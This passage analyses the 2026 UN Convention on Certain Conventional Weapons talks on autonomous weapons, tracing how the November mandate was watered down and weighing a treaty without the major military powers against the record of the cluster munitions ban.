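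The elements also include measures for complying with humanitarian law. States should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. States cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

In August, before the last session, the ICRC had called the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations. It was less satisfied with the final version, saying in a working paper summarised by 日本時事新聞 that the group had not agreed on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support but did not make it into the text. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that American and Russian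 delegates had deleted or diluted other widely supported provisions. This part of the record supports the campaigners, because the group weakened the text to reach consensus.

### The proposals for November

The expert group's mandate ended with the report, so the seventh review conference, from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what came next. In August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric said the conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). Human Rights Watch, which had advised states in 2022 to use another forum, was also still pressing the CCW to act, warning that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

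In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. They wanted to settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of repeating the earlier discussions. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the issue, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

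Six days later, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The vote somewhat overstates support for a treaty, because "an instrument" need not be binding.

The United States proposed a non-binding document as an alternative in a working paper of 4 November. States could apply it at once without ratifying it, and revise it as technology and military practice changed. The first version would be ready by the end of 2029, and the expert group would report to the next review conference in 2031. The United States argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had demonstrated a need for new legal limits. Russia also preferred voluntary guidelines and open-ended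 discussion.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. Most of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. The fullest account of it is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, from a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. The wording changed as follows:

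| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
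| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument of undecided legal force |

The Thursday text also narrowed the instrument's purpose. It would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". On Friday, few delegates seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework treaty.

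Treaty supporters made Friday night's concessions to win over Russia and the United States. By 2 a.m. they had given up the commitment to a binding protocol. Russia still reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold blames both powers in the headline, but in this account only Russia forced the last change. The United States had earlier opposed a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to a Swissinfo report quoted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

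Stop Killer Robots advised supporters of a treaty to block the result, but none did. They let through a mandate they disliked, as Mexico had in 2006.

The conference adopted the mandate in the early hours of 21 November. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the final document, the expert group must write an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", that specifies how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group must also consider whether that law needs codifying and developing. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. The report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

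The United States got the ten days a year it had asked for, but neither an explicitly voluntary document nor the 2031 date. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called the result "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, because Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. There is some basis for the hopeful reading, because the group now has to write the instrument itself, whereas in 2021 it had to "elaborate" only "possible measures" and in 2023 only elements of an instrument. A treaty also remains possible.

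The ICRC called the conference a missed opportunity, though it saw the number of states backing negotiations as a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the coalition's count halfway through the week. If all 98 were CCW members, they made up 77 percent of the convention's parties, enough to pass a negotiating mandate under a two-thirds rule, but the count may include some non-members. Even so, the November 2026 outcome is much better evidence for the campaigners' premise than the 2006 refusal they usually cite, because this time a large majority probably existed and the consensus rule stopped it.

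The expert group must also adopt its 2028 report by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a recommendation for a protocol, and any supporter of a treaty could block a recommendation for voluntary guidelines.

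## The claim that a treaty made without the main military powers does more

Any CCW member could block a protocol on autonomous weapons again in 2028. Many campaigners therefore want the states that favour binding rules to negotiate elsewhere, and to vote if they cannot all agree. They accept that the main military powers would probably stay away, but think a strong treaty would still do more good than a weak one that those powers joined, because it would create a stigma against the weapons that restrains non-members too.

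Bonnie Docherty argued in Just Security (2023) that a treaty made without the main military powers does more, citing the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Docherty wrote that the stigma had pressed some non-members, such as the United States, to stop using the weapons. On this view, countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons should decide what kind of treaty they need and then pick a forum that can deliver it.

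### Ways around the veto

A stand-alone process begins when a government invites others to negotiate outside the UN, as Canada did on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. The organisers can set a deadline and reserve full participation for states that endorse the goal. According to Human Rights Watch, the landmine process took 14 months and the cluster munitions process, known as the Oslo Process, took 15.

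The UN General Assembly can also call a negotiating conference. In 2016, 123 states voted for one on nuclear weapons, which produced a treaty in 2017 after about four weeks of meetings. The nuclear-armed states declined to attend, so the delegations that came mostly agreed on the aim. Non-governmental organisations had less access than in the Oslo Process and could not enter the closed meetings on the final text. By October 2022 the treaty had 68 parties, none of them nuclear-armed.

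A less familiar option is to use Article 8 of the CCW itself. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that any member can propose a protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all members for their views, and if at least 65 agree, a negotiating conference must follow. States outside the CCW could also attend.

| Route | What starts it | Who takes part | How states adopt the text |
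|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone process | An invitation from one or more governments | States that endorse the goal, with others as observers | By a two-thirds vote if necessary, as in the landmine and Oslo rules |
| General Assembly | A resolution | Any UN member | By a two-thirds vote if necessary, as in 2017 |
| CCW Article 8 | Agreement of at least 65 CCW members | Any state | Disputed, but by CCW custom only by consensus |

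Supporters of a treaty may already have enough votes to call an Article 8 conference, since 70 CCW members had backed negotiations on the expert group's text by September 2026. But endorsing a text is a smaller step than calling a conference against the wishes of Russia and the United States. No single state could veto the calling of the conference, but if Tim Caughley's reading of Article 8 is right, one state could still block the finished protocol.

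The General Assembly route has wide support, but that support has barely changed in two years. The disarmament committee's 2024 resolution received 161 votes for and three against, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The 2025 resolution received 156 votes, and the October 2026 resolution received 163. Votes against rose from three in 2024 to five in 2026.

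These votes do not measure support for leaving the CCW. The 2024 resolution, which the full Assembly passed by 166 to 3, created a new forum for discussion (Human Rights Watch 2024) but gave it no power to negotiate. In 2025 Stop Killer Robots asked for a more ambitious resolution that would set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. The resolution that followed in October 2026 called on the CCW to do the negotiating. In September 2025, the 42 countries that said they were ready for negotiations also specified that these should be "within the CCW" (Automated Decision Research).

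Calls to leave the talks grew louder after the November 2026 conference. On the day it ended, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank on AI risks, urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard" (*Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026). He did not name the assembly, but the UN General Assembly is the obvious candidate.

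Three days later, Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, still spoke of an "Oslo Process" for autonomous weapons as a possibility. He told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that it would depend on what the CCW achieved in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the pro-treaty majority had the will to act. In 2006, by contrast, Norway announced its process before the review conference had closed. Campaigners have been ready to leave the CCW for much longer than most governments have. After the 2021 review conference, Stop Killer Robots told states that the public would support them outside the CCW.

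### What happened after states bet on the 2008 ban

According to the United Nations record, when the 2011 draft protocol failed, the French ambassador, Eric Danon, said that CCW members were betting on the Convention on Cluster Munitions to restrain or end the use of these weapons worldwide. France belonged to that convention but had always doubted that it would be enough, given the attitude of the major producers and users. Danon said that only time would tell whether stigma could stop them.

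The ban has worked well among its members. The convention had 111 parties and 12 further signatories in May 2023. By then, members had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks, or nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions containing 178 million submunitions, according to the 2022 Cluster Munition Monitor, the campaigners' annual survey. Human Rights Watch found no report of use by any member since 2008. These states had chosen to give up the weapons, so their record does not show that the treaty can influence other states. But it did turn their intentions into duties with deadlines.

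The evidence on non-members is weaker. Docherty noted that the United States had not used cluster munitions since 2003, apart from one attack in Yemen. That pause began five years before the ban, so the ban cannot have started it, though it may have helped prolong it. American forces also spent much of that period fighting insurgents, who present fewer of the massed targets these weapons are designed to hit. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that many of the 47 non-members with stocks were phasing them out. They may be doing so partly because of stigma and partly because they routinely replace old ammunition.

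The war in Ukraine was a much harder test of the treaty. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which had joined it, both used cluster munitions after the full-scale invasion of February 2022, and by May 2023 the weapons had caused hundreds of civilian casualties. Syrian government forces, also outside the treaty, had used them repeatedly from 2012. Docherty acknowledged the attacks in Ukraine but pointed to the international condemnation of them and to NATO states' refusal to give Ukraine cluster munitions.

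That refusal ended within six weeks, when the United States announced in July 2023 that it would send Ukraine artillery shells filled with submunitions. Further deliveries followed. President Joe Biden explained that Ukraine was running out of ordinary ammunition. Britain, Canada and Spain, which had all joined the ban, distanced themselves from the decision. Stigma seems to have made the transfers politically awkward and may have delayed them, but it did not prevent them once the shortage became serious.

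In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention, citing the threat from Russia. In 2011 it had wanted a CCW protocol alongside the ban. One withdrawal barely changes the size of the membership, but it is a worrying sign that other members may leave when a neighbour outside the treaty has large stocks of cluster munitions and seems likely to attack.

A strong treaty can also bind non-members if its rules become customary law, which forms when states generally follow a rule out of a sense of legal duty. Danon said in 2011 that it would take many years to learn whether the ban had become customary. Israel's delegate denied that the ban could be the basis for a custom at all, and said that Israel and several other key states rejected it. Since 2022, large military powers have openly used and supplied cluster munitions, which has made it harder for the ban to become customary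 law.

The use of cluster munitions has not ended, so the gamble has failed by Danon's test. Campaigners can fairly answer that no treaty should have to meet that standard, and that the weapons might have been used more without the ban.

### What the rejected protocol might have changed

Even if the gamble on the ban failed, the protocol would not necessarily have done better. Nobody can know which states would have ratified it or kept to it under pressure, but its terms allow some inferences about specific events.

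The protocol would probably not have kept cluster munitions out of the fighting in Ukraine in 2022. Russia and Ukraine both supported it, but American amendments on the last afternoon had removed all its limits on use. Both armies could have kept newer munitions with a safeguard indefinitely, and those without one until at least 2023 by taking the full deferral.

The draft protocol might have mattered more for the American deliveries of cluster shells to Ukraine. In July 2023 Pentagon officials said that the shells chosen had a failure rate of no more than 2.35 percent. The draft's limit was 1 percent, so any of those shells without a self-destruct device or another safeguard would have failed its standards. States could not have deferred the ban on transferring such weapons, so sending them would have been illegal if the United States had ratified the protocol and stayed in it. This is the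 best example of a restraint that the 2008 ban could not provide, although a government that wanted to help Ukraine might have withdrawn from the protocol.

The protocol would have had a large effect on old stocks, at least in numbers, though many of the munitions were obsolete. By Spector's figures, the United States alone would have given up more munitions than all members of the 2008 ban had destroyed by 2022, but by Goose's figures it would have given up fewer submunitions than they had destroyed. Danon estimated that the protocol would affect four to five times as many munitions as the ban. That would be 6 to 7.5 million munitions, if 1.5 million is the right figure for the ban.

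Clearing land would have helped civilians whether or not anyone ever fired the old munitions. Ukraine's delegate told the conference that the protocol would have required his country to clear more than 200,000 hectares of former Soviet training grounds. But opponents feared most that a UN protocol would make cluster munitions respectable again. States never adopted the protocol, so no evidence can show how large that harm would have been.

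### The case for keeping the military powers in the talks

Several governments argued in 2011 that rules on a weapon are worth most when the states that own it accept them. Cuba, which did not join the objection by 50 states, called the CCW the right place for the talks because it brought together producers, users and other interested parties. India said the protocol would have had a real effect on the main owners of cluster munitions and left room for stricter rules later. Finland regretted losing a binding agreement to which all the major users and producers were committed.

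The landmine treaties offer some support for this view. China, India, Russia and the United States have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but all four are bound by the CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996. Those rules are weak, but they are the only treaty limits specific to these mines that the four have accepted.

The argument for including the main military powers is stronger in one respect for autonomous weapons. If the leading developers stayed out of a treaty, its members could refuse to build or buy the weapons, but the developers could still sell them to others. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has warned that such systems could soon become widely accessible. The risk of such sales may be one reason why organisations that want strict rules kept backing the CCW in 2026. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked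 states to start negotiating a new CCW protocol.

After the November conference, its chair said that all 128 participating states had agreed to start drafting an instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). A stand-alone process could not have offered such broad agreement. But having the military powers take part is useful only if they are willing to accept limits. In 2011 the United States, Russia and India wanted a protocol and said they would give up weapons to get one. In 2026 the United States and Russia opposed any commitment to binding rules. Even if the CCW adopted a protocol despite their doubts, they could still refuse to ratify it.

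In a 2022 report for Human Rights Watch, Docherty argued that if opponents stay away, the remaining states can work on the details of a treaty instead of debating whether to have one, and the absentees can join later. The Oslo Process also attracted countries that owned and produced cluster munitions, including Britain, France and Germany, so a treaty made without the largest powers can still include states that have weapons to give up. It is unknown how many countries with advanced weapons programmes would join a similar process on autonomous weapons.

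### Whether the two weapons are alike

Cluster munitions are physical objects, so the 2008 treaty could define them by features an inspector can check, such as the number and weight of the submunitions, and members could count what they destroyed. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer have pointed out that autonomy is harder to define and verify because it is a function that many different systems can have. The same drone might wait for a person to approve each target one day and, after a software change, choose its own targets the next, so there would be no stockpile to destroy in the ordinary sense.

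Campaigners have a good reply to the objection about definition. The treaty Docherty described would prohibit weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and require such control over all others, so it would not depend on a list of banned objects. Users would have to be able to understand and predict what a system does, and to limit where and for how long it operates. CCW members have also agreed on a definition, though Aurel Sari's criticism suggests they may not all interpret it the same way.

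Verification is the more serious problem, and it weakens the claim about stigma. Cluster munitions leave unexploded bomblets that investigators can photograph and identify. A drone's wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose the target, and the army that launched it controls any records that would. An accused government could say that an operator was in charge. Condemnation would then affect non-members less than it affected users of cluster munitions, and even members might have trouble checking on one another.

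Reporting on current wars already shows this difficulty. Deen introduced drones as the main example of autonomous weapons and then described drone strikes on civilians in Ukraine and Sudan. Many military drones have human pilots, and Deen did not say whether software or a person had picked the targets. Stop Killer Robots was more careful to distinguish autonomous weapons from military AI in general. It wrote that armies were deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and that reports had linked military AI "more broadly" to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza.

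Identifiable victims were central to the campaign against cluster munitions. Survivors spoke at the Oslo conferences, and the bomblets Israel had left in Lebanon gave the talks much of their urgency. Campaigners against autonomous weapons argue that waiting for the same kind of evidence would mean waiting for more people to die, and that states banned blinding lasers before any army had used them. That is a sound reason to act early, but autonomous weapons are already in use and armies increasingly value drones. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has called drones the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation. By contrast, the cluster munitions that most Oslo participants gave up were losing importance.

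The two cases also differ because supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have no stricter treaty to fall back on. Campaigners can cite this as a reason to leave the CCW, since a stand-alone treaty would give them a standard to defend if the main military powers later offered a weak protocol. But the treaty's supporters might then reject that protocol, as the 50 states did in 2011, and leave countries outside the treaty with no specific rules.

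In an August 2026 paper, Stop Killer Robots told states that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum, and that those willing to make rules should go ahead even if others refused. The coalition also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the CCW expert group had not addressed. A process without Russia and the United States would be more likely to adopt such a ban, but the ban would not bind either country.
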